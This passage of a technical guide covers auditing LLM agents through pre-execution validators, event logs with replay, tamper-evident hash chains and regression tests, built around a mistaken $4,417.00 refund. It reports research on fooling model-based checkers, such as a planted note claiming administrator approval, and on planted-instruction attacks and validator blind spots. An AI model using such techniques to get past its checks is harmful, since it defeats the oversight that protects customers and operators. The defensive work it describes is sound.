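| Rule version | refund-rules 15 | refund-rules 15 |
| Failed rules | amount_within_balance | none |
| Verdict | reject | allow |
| Reason returned | Amount must be above 0 and at most 38.00. | none |

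The rule version matters because rules change. Version 14 had no rule about amounts, so it would have allowed the $4,417.00. An auditor who sees only "allow" can't tell whether the rule was missing or didn't work. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that copies the policy into a fixed snapshot at deployment, so later edits can't alter the rules in force. Before a new version takes over, the system runs it alongside the old one and compares their verdicts.

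If the facts and the rule version are recorded, anyone can recompute a verdict that came from plain code. Sankar and colleagues recomputed the verdicts for all 7,720 decisions in their guarded airline, retail and telecom runs, and all of them matched the originals.

How far an auditor can rely on these records depends partly on what happens when the validator itself crashes, perhaps because a tool update has renamed a field. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, so the call goes ahead and the harness logs the error, while LEANGUARD fails closed and denies the call. Failing open avoids needless blocks, but a broken check then protects nothing, and its "allow" record looks the same as one from a working check unless the error has its own field. For payments, failing closed seems safer.

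The other case is a payment request that times out. The shop's database may still show no refund, so a second attempt would pass every rule and the customer could receive the money twice. LEANGUARD records a reservation before the tool runs and keeps it until the outcome is known, so a one-time operation cannot run again in the meantime.

### Rules about what happened earlier

Some rules depend on the order of events in a run, such as the rule that a policy check must come before a refund. The current database may not show that order.

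FORGE, a system built by Palumbo and colleagues, enforces rules of this type. It keeps a graph of the run, linking each message, tool call and result to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research that can follow these links through any number of steps.

In one demonstration, a coding agent may not publish its changes with the command `git push` until a security scanner has passed every edit. The agent added a search page that was open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands into a form. The steps were:

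1. The agent tried to push. FORGE found an edit with no passing scan after it and denied the command.
2. The agent read the reason and ran the scanner, which reported the vulnerability.
3. The agent rewrote the query, and this time the scan passed.
4. The agent ran a second scanner that looks for leaked passwords and keys, which also passed, and FORGE allowed the push.

A scan counts only if it comes after the edit, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing later. FORGE reads the scanner's output, so the model's claim that a scan passed has no effect. The rule still can't catch problems that the scanner misses.

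### Code and models as validators

Code can check facts in the records, such as amounts, dates, ownership and the order of events. But the shop's database does not record whether the customer wanted a refund or a replacement lamp. Checking that requires reading the conversation, which in practice takes another language model.

A coded check makes the same mistake every time, as the baggage gate did, so once someone finds the cause, one correction fixes every case. A model's mistakes depend on wording and are harder to predict. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), three models used as policy checkers, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude Haiku, let through 10 to 17% of violations. An attacker can also target the checker. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) added to the text that model-based checkers read a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval. For 8 of the 11 models tested, the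 share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two approaches in a system called JevAct. Code examines the tool records. A separate model called Kev then answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the change, and gives a probability for each answer. An answer counts as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If the code or the answers show a problem, the agent receives the reason and may revise its call. After two revisions, the next proposal goes through unchecked, so a bad call can still run.

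With GPT-4.1 as the agent, one run of each of the 50 airline tasks gave these results.

| Validator | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev | 72.0% |

Most of the gain came from code. Adding Kev raised the score by four points, but that is only two tasks, too few to show that Kev helped. The second row tests whether a second chance alone helps the agent, and for GPT-4.1 it did not. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, sending calls back without checking them worked as well as the full system, so a rise in success alone doesn't prove that a validator's verdicts are accurate.

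A model-based validator also needs retesting when its own model changes, even if the agent stays the same. The JevAct study replayed 260 labelled calls through three sizes of Kev, with identical questions and the same 5% threshold. Of the 69 bad calls among the shorter inputs, the largest Kev caught 21, the middle one 8 and the smallest none. Raising the middle model's threshold to 10% increased its catches to 16 without adding a false alarm, so much of the loss came from using a threshold tuned to a different model. The middle and largest models agreed 97% of the time on whether an agent was giving up too early, so a team that tested only that decision would have thought the swap was safe.

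Some validators that look deterministic have the same weakness. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules are fixed and checked by a solver before deployment. But at run time, a language model fills in some of the facts that the rules use, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets one wrong, a correct rule gives the wrong verdict. The decision record should therefore show which facts came from a model and give that model's fixed version name rather than an alias.

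### What these checks cannot prevent

Ray's paper is mostly about which policies a check before execution can enforce. Such a check can enforce a cap on refunds, because the validator can recognise the call that would break it. It can't enforce "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because nobody knows whether the confirmation will come when the agent proposes the payment. Blocking the payment would also stop the runs that would have confirmed it, and no later check can recall the money once it has gone. The shop can avoid the problem by replacing the payment and confirmation tools with one that pays and then confirms in code.

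When a rule depends on a model's judgement, the team has to choose between missing violations and blocking legitimate calls. Ray ran a small agent through 949 episodes in which attackers had planted instructions in the material it read. The results with two model-based gates were as follows.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
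| Lenient | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The lenient gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

Fixed rules can also make an agent fail at ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for planted instructions, Palumbo and colleagues cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% with rules about where each argument came from, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

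Teams can't work out a gate's effect from old logs, because an agent behaves differently after a block. It may give up, find a permitted route or try something worse. In paired runs of 389 tasks, Ray's lenient gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate in place. Some of those 22 may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, subtracting the bad calls in an ungated log would have greatly overestimated the gate's benefit.

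A validator also checks only the calls that pass through it. If the refund agent can run shell commands and has access to the payment provider's key, it can send a payment request without using the refund tool. FORGE's guarantee excludes network traffic and other actions outside the points it monitors. Validators can also miss harm in the text an agent sends to customers. In the LEANGUARD tests, attacks that caused harm through the agent's reply succeeded in 30% of customer-service and travel runs with the guard and 41% without it.

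An allowed action can still be wrong. For example, a customer may have two orders that qualify for a refund, and the agent may refund the one she wanted to keep. The refund breaks no rule because the rules cover what the shop permits, not what she asked for. In the JevAct study, 42 of 101 incorrect airline calls failed none of the questions that the system had derived from the policy. "Allow" in a decision record means only that the call broke none of the rules in the version it was checked against.

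### What the records reveal after an upgrade

Each decision record stores what the model proposed separately from what the shop's systems did. This is useful after an upgrade because a validator can hide a change in the model.

Suppose the old model gets the amount wrong in one refund in 200, and the new model in one in 20. At a thousand refunds a day, rejections rise from about 5 to about 50. If the model corrects each amount after reading the reason for the rejection, every customer still receives the right sum, and a test of final results alone shows no difference. But the shop now depends much more on the validator. If the validator crashes and fails open, it will let through ten times as many wrong payments as before. The new model may also be making more of the mistakes that no rule covers, such as refunding the full $38.00 to a customer who asked for $10.00 off a scratched lamp.

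FORGE's airline results show how much a validator can narrow the gap between models.

| Model | Success without rules | Success with rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |

If a company had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.2 and kept the rules on, success would have fallen by 3.5 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Without the rules, the difference between the two models was 19.5 points.

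Rejection rates differ a good deal between models. In the JevAct airline runs, the validator rejected 0.39 proposals per run from GPT-4.1, 0.08 from Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.03 from Qwen3.8-27B. If the requests, tool data and validator stay the same, a change of that size after an upgrade is good evidence that the new model proposes different actions, but it does not show whether the new model is better.

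A low rejection rate is easy to misread because it can mean that the model chooses well or that it does very little. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tested models that manage traffic between servers and logged each proposed plan next to the one that ran. Fixed limits corrected 5.2% of the steps from one small model, but none from the two models that performed perfectly and none from Granite 4.0 350M, which hardly did anything. Similarly, if a model stops issuing refunds, the refund validator will have nothing to reject, so the shop should track the number of proposals as well as the share rejected.

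The wording of a denial also affects the number of blocked calls. When Sankar and colleagues added an explanation to each denial, that number fell from 983 to 719 with the same models and rules, partly because the agents stopped repeating the same call. The number of distinct actions denied fell less, from 620 to 526, so it is the steadier measure. Counting denials separately for each rule also helps, because a drop in denials for late refunds can hide a rise in denials for wrong amounts.

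The shop can measure how much a new model depends on the validator by running the old and new models on the same requests against a copy of its database, once with the checks on and once with them off. The runs without checks show what each model would do unaided, and the runs with checks show whether it recovers after a rejection. Each rule the shop repairs along the way needs its own test, starting with the failure that exposed the flaw.

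## Keeping a run as an event log with checkpoints

A decision record covers one proposed call. To find out where the 4417.00 in the lamp refund came from, an investigator also needs the prompt the model received, the lookup result in that prompt, and the order of events. In many agents, the harness writes this material to a log that is separate from the agent's working state. If the two differ, the investigator has to guess which is right.

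Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, proposes making the log the primary record. Nakajima also wrote BabyAGI, an early agent program from 2023, and the new system, ActiveGraph, is its successor. ActiveGraph has no separate state that code can edit directly. It keeps an append-only list of events and computes the state from them, much as a bank can compute a balance from the deposits and withdrawals. Database engineers call this event sourcing. In symbols,

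S_n = f(S_{n−1}, e_n)

where S_n is the state after event n, e_n is the event, and f is ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same inputs. The lamp refund, under the old rules that did not check amounts, might leave this log:

| Event | Type | Caused by | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Customer request | none | refund for order 4417 |
| 2 | Tool result | 1 | total 38.00; refunded 0.00; delivered 4 May |
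| 3 | Policy check | 2 | 6 days since delivery; within 30 |
| 4 | Model request | 3 | full prompt; shopmodel-2026-03-01; request hash |
| 5 | Model response | 4 | issue_refund, order 4417, amount 4417.00 |
| 6 | Validator verdict | 5 | refund-rules 14; allow |
| 7 | Tool result | 6 | payment of 4417.00 succeeded |

Applying the first six events gives a state with "refunded 0.00", and applying the seventh changes it to 4417.00. The investigator can use the "caused by" column to trace the payment back to the model request that led to it, but not to find out why the model chose that amount.

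### Replaying a run without calling the model

Rerunning the agent's code would normally mean calling the model again, and the model might answer 38.00 this time. ActiveGraph avoids this by saving each model call as two events, a request and a response, and matching them with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing a single character of the data changes the fingerprint.

The request hash covers the system message, the user messages, the model identifier, the tool definitions and the required output format. During a replay, the code builds its request as before and ActiveGraph computes the hash. If a recorded response has the same hash, the code gets that response without calling a model. Tool results work the same way, with a key made from the tool's name and arguments.

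A full replay uses the recorded result at every boundary, so the lamp refund is 4417.00 every time. Nakajima notes that only the replay is deterministic. Repeated replays therefore don't show how often the model makes this mistake.

ActiveGraph has two replay modes:

- Permissive replay, the default when loading a run, takes the events from the log. If someone has edited a prompt so that its hash no longer matches, ActiveGraph makes a fresh model call and adds the result to the new run.
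- Strict replay runs the agent's code again on the recorded responses and compares each new event with the saved one. It stops with an error at the first event that differs.

The request hash includes the model identifier, so a model upgrade changes every hash, and strict replay would stop at the first model request, before the new model had run. Strict replay tests the code around the model. Testing the model itself requires a replay with some boundaries run live, which the next section covers. If the log contains only an alias, such as "shopmodel-latest", the hashes still match after the provider switches versions, and a team that thinks it is testing the new model may be reading the old model's recorded answers.

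### A clock in the code

Deterministic replay also requires that the agent's code not read the clock, draw random numbers or create random identifiers directly, and that it reach the outside world only through the model and tool functions that ActiveGraph records. No program checks these rules when an engineer writes the code, so a violation can go unnoticed until someone replays the run.

Suppose that the shop's policy check, event 3, counts the days since delivery like this:

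```python
days = (now() - order.delivered).days
```

On 10 May, the code returns 6 days and the check passes. On 9 June, an auditor replays the run. Permissive replay loads the saved event 3, with its value of 6 days, and reproduces the correct state. Strict replay runs the code again, which now returns 36 days because the clock reads 9 June. The new event 3 ("36 days; outside 30") differs from the saved one, so the replay stops there and reports the event.

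The repair is to use the time stored in the log:

```python
days = (event.timestamp - order.delivered).days
```

This returns 6 on any date, and strict replay passes. Without strict replay, the auditor could have run the policy code by hand in June and concluded that the shop had broken its own 30-day rule.

Nakajima calls a successful strict replay proof that the run is reproducible, which is slightly too strong. If the auditor had replayed the faulty version on the afternoon of 10 May, it would have returned 6 again and the replay would have passed. A team that wants to catch a bug that depends on the clock should replay old runs or change the test machine's clock.

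### Forking, and what the paper tested

A fork copies a run's events up to a chosen point and continues from there with its own log. An investigator could fork the lamp refund after event 5, load version 15 of the refund rules, and see whether the validator now rejects the 4417.00. The first five events come from the recording, so they don't have to be run again. Nakajima gives the example of a 200-step run with one setting changed at step 150, where the team only has to run the steps from 150 onward. ActiveGraph can then list which objects and links in the state differ between the two runs.

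However, the model runs live after the fork, so some of those differences may be due to chance. Tools also run live, so a fork that reaches the payment step will pay the customer again unless the investigator has connected it to a copy of the payment system.

The paper evaluates ActiveGraph with a demonstration in which it researched three companies for an imaginary investor and wrote a memo on each. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run produced a byte-identical log. But both runs used recorded responses that ship with the software, and no model ran, so the matching logs show only that the surrounding code is deterministic on this example. Nakajima does not claim better task performance than other frameworks and did not test whether auditors find mistakes faster.

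Nakajima also lists practical gaps. ActiveGraph rebuilds state from the first event, so restoring a run with a million events means replaying all of them. Changing the format of an event requires converting the old logs. The paper leaves open how to order events when several agents write at once.

### Checkpoints and traces in LangGraph

LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, saves the state itself. An agent in LangGraph is a graph of functions. After each step, the framework stores a checkpoint with the current values, the next function to run and a pointer to the parent checkpoint. Loading a checkpoint is quick because the state is already computed.

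Nakajima writes that most frameworks cannot fork a run, and that those that can usually have to rerun the earlier steps. LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains that LangGraph, by contrast, starts a fork from the saved checkpoint without rerunning those steps and keeps the original history intact.

LangGraph's "replay", unlike ActiveGraph's, reruns everything after the chosen checkpoint, including model calls and requests to outside services, and may give different results. An engineer who expects it to read back recorded results could send a second refund while investigating the first.

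A checkpoint also leaves out much of what an investigator wants. In the LangChain forum thread *What is the equivalent of a transaction log for agent systems*, Tanishq1030 asked which record to trust after a bad outcome. Another user, pawel-twardziak, replied that the answer is split between the checkpoint and the trace, a separate record that engineers use for debugging.

| | Checkpoint | Trace |
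| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | state after a step; next step; parent checkpoint; human approvals | exact prompt; model settings; raw completion; timing and order of tool calls |
| Main use | resuming or forking a run | finding out what the model saw and wrote |
| Why it may be missing | the process crashed before saving it, or the team deleted it | the tracing system kept only a sample, or dropped data under load |

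The reply recommends saving the model's requests and responses in your own database if they may be needed as evidence. Checkpoints also need to be saved reliably, because LangGraph's "exit" mode saves nothing until the run ends. If the process crashes just after the $4,417.00 payment in a new conversation, the money is gone and LangGraph has no record that the run started. According to LangChain's documentation for the JavaScript version, even the safest of the three modes can lose recent checkpoints in a crash.

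The harness can log a payment before attempting it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime whose trace should contain three events, in order, for every tool call that runs: the permission decision, the start, and the completion or failure. If a payment has a start event but no completion or failure event, an investigator knows to check with the bank. The paper's evidence is three case studies with no measurements, but the rule is easy to adopt.

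### What to save for a later comparison

Several fields needed to compare two versions of an agent are easy to lose because no one needs them on the day of the run.

| Field | What to save | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | provider and fixed version name | an alias does not identify the model that ran |
| Sampling settings | temperature, other sampling limits, and the seed if the provider accepts one | a changed setting can look like a changed model |
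| Prompt | template version and the full assembled text | retrieved documents and memories are not in the template |
| Tool schemas | version and hash of the names, descriptions and argument types | a renamed field can change what the model writes |
| Harness | code version and configuration | an update may coincide with the upgrade |
| Model response | raw text and tool calls, before any parsing | a parser can hide or cause an error |
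| Tool results | full result, time and any error | the same lookup may return something else next month |
| Validator | verdict, rule version and facts read | a stricter rule can look like a worse model |
| State | values before and after each step | the final state alone doesn't locate the error |
| Approvals | who approved what, under which policy version, and how often the agent used the approval | a retry can spend one approval twice |

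LangGraph saves the approver's answer in the checkpoint, but according to the forum reply, LangGraph's approval format has no field for the approver's role or the policy version, so the shop would have to add both.

Logging the full prompt matters more than logging its template version. If the shop's memory system starts inserting an old complaint into every refund request, the prompt changes while the template version stays the same. An investigator who finds only "refund-prompt 8" in the log would probably blame the model.

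### Changes of state that logs miss

A log of every model call and tool call can still omit the step where a run went wrong. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) examine how the harness moves information, such as from the conversation into long-term memory. They count eight kinds of transfer, three of which are especially easy to overlook.

When the history grows too long for the model, the harness replaces older turns with a summary, a step called context compaction. Suppose the customer wrote at the start, "Please don't refund my old card, it's cancelled." If the summary omits this, the agent may refund the old card, and every logged tool call will look normal. In one benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept on average only 17% of such user constraints. Copying the constraints into a separate list preserved most of them. The harness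 should therefore save the list before and after each compaction, with a link to the full text. A simple program can check that an order number was kept, but checking that a reworded instruction still means the same thing requires a model.

Memory consolidation merges notes from several runs. A customer's claim, "the last agent said I can return things after 30 days", may become the note "this customer can return things after 30 days". The note no longer shows that the claim came from the customer, so a later agent may treat it as shop policy. A study that Shah and Kathrotia cite found this failure in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Tracing such a note requires a log that identifies its source texts and labels how much authority each one had.

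Rollback restores an earlier state after something goes wrong. The harness can delete the abandoned turns from the conversation, but the inference server may still hold their KV cache, the intermediate results it saves to avoid processing the same text again. In another cited study, leftovers in this cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request didn't contain the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache corrected all 25 decisions.

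This last failure undermines the request hash, because the hash covers only the request text and the model's input included more than that. The log would contain an ordinary prompt followed by an inexplicable answer. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open across the rollback. They recommend saving the cache's identifier with each rollback, or noting that the provider doesn't reveal it, which is common with commercial models.

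They tested their records on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a deliberately inserted fault. The comparison included a log of tool calls and a log in the format of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software.

| Records | Faults detected | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
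| Transfer records, checks in code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The links between pieces of text mattered most. Without them, the records led to the right step in only 48.3% of faulty runs, down from 98.3%.

The gap between the old and new records is probably much smaller in practice. Shah and Kathrotia inserted the faults at the same transfers that their records cover, and they had designed the records to catch all six types of fault. The six did not include a wrong refund amount, which a plain tool log captures well. They have not yet tested the records on live agents in production, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured how well a model can check for lost constraints in real failures. The experiment does show that a log can record every tool call and still be of little use for this class of error.

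### Detecting an edited log

An investigator also has to trust that nobody has changed the log since the run. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each record's hash includes the hash of the record before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record and H is the hash function. If an employee changes the payment in event 7 to 38.00, the record no longer matches h_7, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. Deleting or reordering events in the middle also breaks the chain.

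But if the employee can edit the log, and the hashes are in the same file, the employee can recompute h_7 and every hash after it so that the altered log passes the check. Deleting records from the end is even easier, because the remaining records still form a valid chain.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*. They logged 12 scripted runs of a simulation in which several agents compete for space and objects, then damaged the logs by deleting, duplicating, swapping or changing records, or by cutting the logs short. When the checker had the original final hash, stored separately, it rejected all 1,332 damaged logs. Without it, the checker accepted all 144 logs cut short after a complete step and all 12 logs whose metadata the researchers had changed before recomputing the hashes. Chen and colleagues conclude that such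 a check establishes that a log is consistent, but not that it is authentic.

The remedy is to send the latest hash at regular intervals to somewhere the people who run the agent cannot edit, such as an outside auditor's server. Shah and Kathrotia describe Agent Flight Recorder, a system that can publish such hashes on a public ledger. If the shop sends a hash once a day, an employee can still rewrite that day's events until the hash is sent.

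A hash can't show that a record was correct when it was written. If the harness writes "38.00" when the payment was 4417.00, the hash chain will protect the wrong number from later changes, so an investigator still has to check the payment provider's ledger.

### Storage, secrets and personal data

Saving every prompt in full stores the same text many times, because the harness resends the whole history with each call. If a run has 50 model calls and each adds 2 kilobytes, the saved prompts take up about 2.5 megabytes, although the run contains only 100 kilobytes of distinct text. The harness can instead save each piece of text once and store each prompt as a list of hashes that point to the pieces.

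Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records work similarly. They average 524 bytes, so a thousand of them take about half a megabyte, plus the text they point to. Agents that work from screenshots need hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers, because the harness can't fetch an old screen again. LangChain warns that checkpoints also accumulate over long conversations and advises teams to delete old ones. Before doing so, a team should save the failed runs it may want to use as tests.

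Secrets such as the payment provider's key should never enter the log. It is safest for the harness to add the key when it runs the tool, so that the key appears in neither the prompt nor the tool call. Agentao also removes sensitive values from the events it passes to other software.

Customers' names and messages are harder to handle, since the investigator may need them. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and putting only keyed hashes of identifiers in the log. A keyed hash depends on a secret key as well as the data. With an ordinary hash, anyone could recover a four-digit order number by hashing all 10,000 possibilities. Storing the text separately also lets the shop delete a customer's message without breaking the hash chain, although it can then no longer replay that run in full.

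In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Under Article 19, providers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, which the National Law Review summarises, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms these dates. A lamp shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

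## Turning a recorded failure into a regression test

After the $4,417.00 refund, the shop adds the rule that compares each refund with the order's balance. It then needs to check that the rule would have stopped this payment, and that nobody later removes it by accident. The test has to start from the wrong decision in the log, because if the shop reran order 4417, the model would almost certainly propose $38.00 and the rule would have nothing to reject.

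*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software for writing such tests. A developer marks the agent's boundaries, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision. Each time a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves an "envelope", an unchangeable record of the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. Chronicle numbers the crossings of each boundary separately, so a loop that calls the model three times through a boundary named "agent" produces agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3].

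Cut-point replay, unlike full replay, lets the developer answer chosen crossings from the record ("stubbing" them) and run the rest live with new code.

### The lamp refund as a test

In one of Chronicle's six test incidents, an agent issues a refund whose amount is the order's identifier, which is nearly the same mistake as the lamp refund. A cut-point test using the shop's own numbers, without the policy check, would look like this.

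| Crossing | Recorded output | In the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| agent[1] | call lookup_order, order 4417 | from the record |
| lookup_order[1] | total 38.00; refunded 0.00 | from the record |
| agent[2] | call issue_refund, order 4417, amount 4417.00 | from the record |
| issue_refund[1] | payment of 4417.00 succeeded | runs live, with the new rule |
| agent[3] | call send_message, "refund of $38.00" | from the record |
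| send_message[1] | sent | from the record |

The test ends with assertions about what the refund tool did. In simplified code (not Chronicle's actual syntax):

```python
def test_order_4417():
    run = replay("order-4417", live=["issue_refund[1]"],
                 database="before-payment")
    result = run["issue_refund[1]"]
    assert result.status == "rejected"
    assert result.failed_rule == "amount_within_balance"
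```

The database setting is easy to forget because an envelope contains the tool's input and output but not the database the tool reads while it runs. The shop's current database shows that order 4417 has already had a refund, so the older rule against second refunds would reject the replayed call. A test that checks only for a rejection would then pass even if someone had deleted the new rule. Restoring the database from before the payment or naming the new rule in the assertion prevents this. Running the test on the unrepaired code first also helps, because a test of the repair should fail there.

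An engineer can decide where to cut by working backwards from the failure. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, give the example of a user who asked an agent to sell $1,000 of stock. The agent sold 1,000 shares at $190 each, and the broker's system reported success. The input to the trading tool was "quantity 1000", which matched the output of the preceding model call. The error therefore came from the model call, and the fix was to add a check to the tool. Chawla and Koul warn that a live payment or deletion needs a sandbox, an isolated copy where the action can do no harm.

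### Why stubbing everything cannot test a repair

Programmers often test one part of a system by stubbing the parts around it. If a test uses an agent's log to stub every boundary, the refund tool's code never runs. The replay returns "payment of 4417.00 succeeded" because the record contains that response, so the test fails in the same way before and after the repair.

Chawla and Koul compared the two methods on their six incidents: the refund, the trade, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. They ran each test on the faulty tool, the repaired tool and a version with a harmless edit. The cut-point tests gave the expected result (fail, pass, pass) on all six. The tests that stubbed everything failed on every faulty tool, but also on every repaired one.

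Recording added very little time, a median of 23 microseconds per crossing. Calls to a small model on a laptop took about three seconds with or without it. Each crossing needed at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage, but the test agents are tiny, and a real agent that resends a long history would need far more.

### Breaking the repair on purpose

A test that passes on the repaired tool may still miss faults introduced later. Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A program makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as > changed to ≥ or an altered number. A test kills a mutant if its result on the mutant differs from its result on the original code.

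From the six repaired tools, Chawla and Koul generated 192 mutants:

- The cut-point tests killed 51, and the tests that stubbed everything killed none.
- Another 110 behaved exactly like the repaired tool on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have killed them.
- The remaining 31 changed details that the tests ignore, such as a status label, but still blocked the unsafe action.

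The tests killed 51 of the 82 mutants that changed behaviour on the recorded input, or 62%. No surviving mutant allowed the recorded unsafe action.

The 110 matter more to someone maintaining the shop's software, because they show how little one incident covers. Chronicle's refund guard is a flat cap on the amount. If the cap is $500 and someone raises it to $4,000, the test still passes because the replayed $4,417.00 is above the new cap. It would also pass if someone broke the tool so that it refused every refund. The shop can add cases by hand around the recorded one to check that the tool allows a refund of $38.00 and refuses one of $38.01.

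Mutation testing can also check how an agent is put together. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) introduces small faults into the specification of which agent may delegate to which, and which tools each may use. Its test set contains 1,084 mutants of ten workflows. An upgrade can introduce similar faults because engineers often edit prompts and permissions when they change the model's name.

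### How strong the evidence is

The paper's results show that the mechanism works on examples built for it. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and assertions together, so the six-out-of-six result does not estimate how many real failures such tests would catch. Every agent used a fixed stand-in for the model, so the perfect reproducibility over 20 replays was partly built in. Each agent had only three steps (model, tool, model), with no loops or retries.

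The comparison is also weak evidence for cut-point replay. The written version of Chawla and Koul's talk includes a short test, written without Chronicle, that passes the recorded quantity to the repaired trading tool and checks that the tool rejects it. For a three-step agent, an ordinary test like that does the same job. Cut-point replay should be more useful when the state before the failure took fifty steps to build up and is tedious to reconstruct by hand, but the paper did not test such a case.

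A replay can also go wrong without warning. Chronicle returns results in the order they were recorded. If the new code crosses a stubbed boundary more or fewer times than the record contains, the replay stops with an error. But if the agent compares orders 4417 and 4502, and the new code looks them up in the opposite order, the count still matches and each lookup returns the other order's data. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends matching recorded results to the call's arguments and the session's state, which would prevent this mix-up. Chronicle also can't control unmarked boundaries, so calls across them run live during the replay.

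Under Song's rule, an incident joins the permanent test set once its fix is merged, and nobody may drop a failing case to get a release through. Cases change only through review, for example when the shop changes its refund policy. Song's paper describes a method and reports no controlled experiment, but the rule suits these failures because any later model could produce the same wrong amount again.

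### Testing a new model with the old model's output

Chawla and Koul did not test their method on a model upgrade. Applying it to one first requires settling whether the model's own boundaries are stubbed.

If the model's recorded outputs are replayed, the new model never runs. The lamp test would feed 4417.00 to the refund tool and pass, whichever model the shop used. This result is still useful because it shows that the shop's software will block this payment if the new model makes the same mistake, and that nobody broke the rule while adapting the harness. But a team that sees all its replay tests pass after an upgrade might conclude that the agent still works, when it has only tested the code around the model.

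Replaying recordings tests even that code incompletely, because the recorded output is in the old model's format. If the new model writes "$4,417.00" where the old one wrote 4417.00, or requests two refunds in one turn, the harness may parse the output wrongly, and replaying old recordings won't expose the error. Song therefore keeps two sets of tests. One uses canned model responses to check the code, and the other runs the candidate model. Song rules out using a cheaper model in the second set because models differ in how well they follow instructions.

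### When the recording no longer fits

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose running the new model live while answering its tool calls from the record, which they call mock replay. In their example, an agent diagnoses database failures, and the team would compare the old and new models' conclusions on the same evidence. They planned a trial on 50 incidents but had no results to report.

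The method works as long as the new model asks for things the old one asked for. In the lamp refund, it may not.

| New model's call | Recordings matched by order | Recordings matched by arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lookup_order, order 4417 | total 38.00 | total 38.00 |
| issue_refund, amount 38.00 | "payment of 4417.00 succeeded" | no recording |
| get_customer, a tool the old model never used | no recording | no recording |

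In the second row, the new model has corrected the mistake, so the recording no longer matches its calls. Matching by order gives the model a false result, which it may then try to correct, while matching by arguments returns no result.

Some benchmarks accept this limitation so that every model is tested under the same conditions. In Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues' *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, so a model that takes a completely new route to the goal fails the task. That may be acceptable for a ranking, but a company that used the same rule to decide on an upgrade could reject a better model.

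*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon recordings stop matching a new run. The experiment rebuilt coding agents' working environments at a point partway through a task, then continued the run from there with a different model and, as a control, with the same model. The rebuilt environment matched the recorded run in 707 of 708 cases. These are the results when the model was switched 30% of the way through.

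| Change of model | First action differed | First action differed in the control | Later recorded steps still valid | Valid in the control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small to large | 74% | 35% | 3% | 27% |
| Large to small | 77% | 6% | 8% | 74% |

At 70% of the way through, more of the remaining steps stayed valid (34% and 39%), though still far fewer than in the controls.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an agent like the shop's. Gonuguntla compared the exact text of commands, so two commands that do the same thing count as different if they are written differently. A coding agent can type anything into a terminal, while a refund agent has a handful of tools with two or three arguments each. The two models tested were also small and compressed, and solved at most 3% of the tasks. But with any agent, some mismatches after an upgrade will be ordinary variation, since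 a small model often departed from its own recording even at temperature zero.

### Sandboxes and simulated tools

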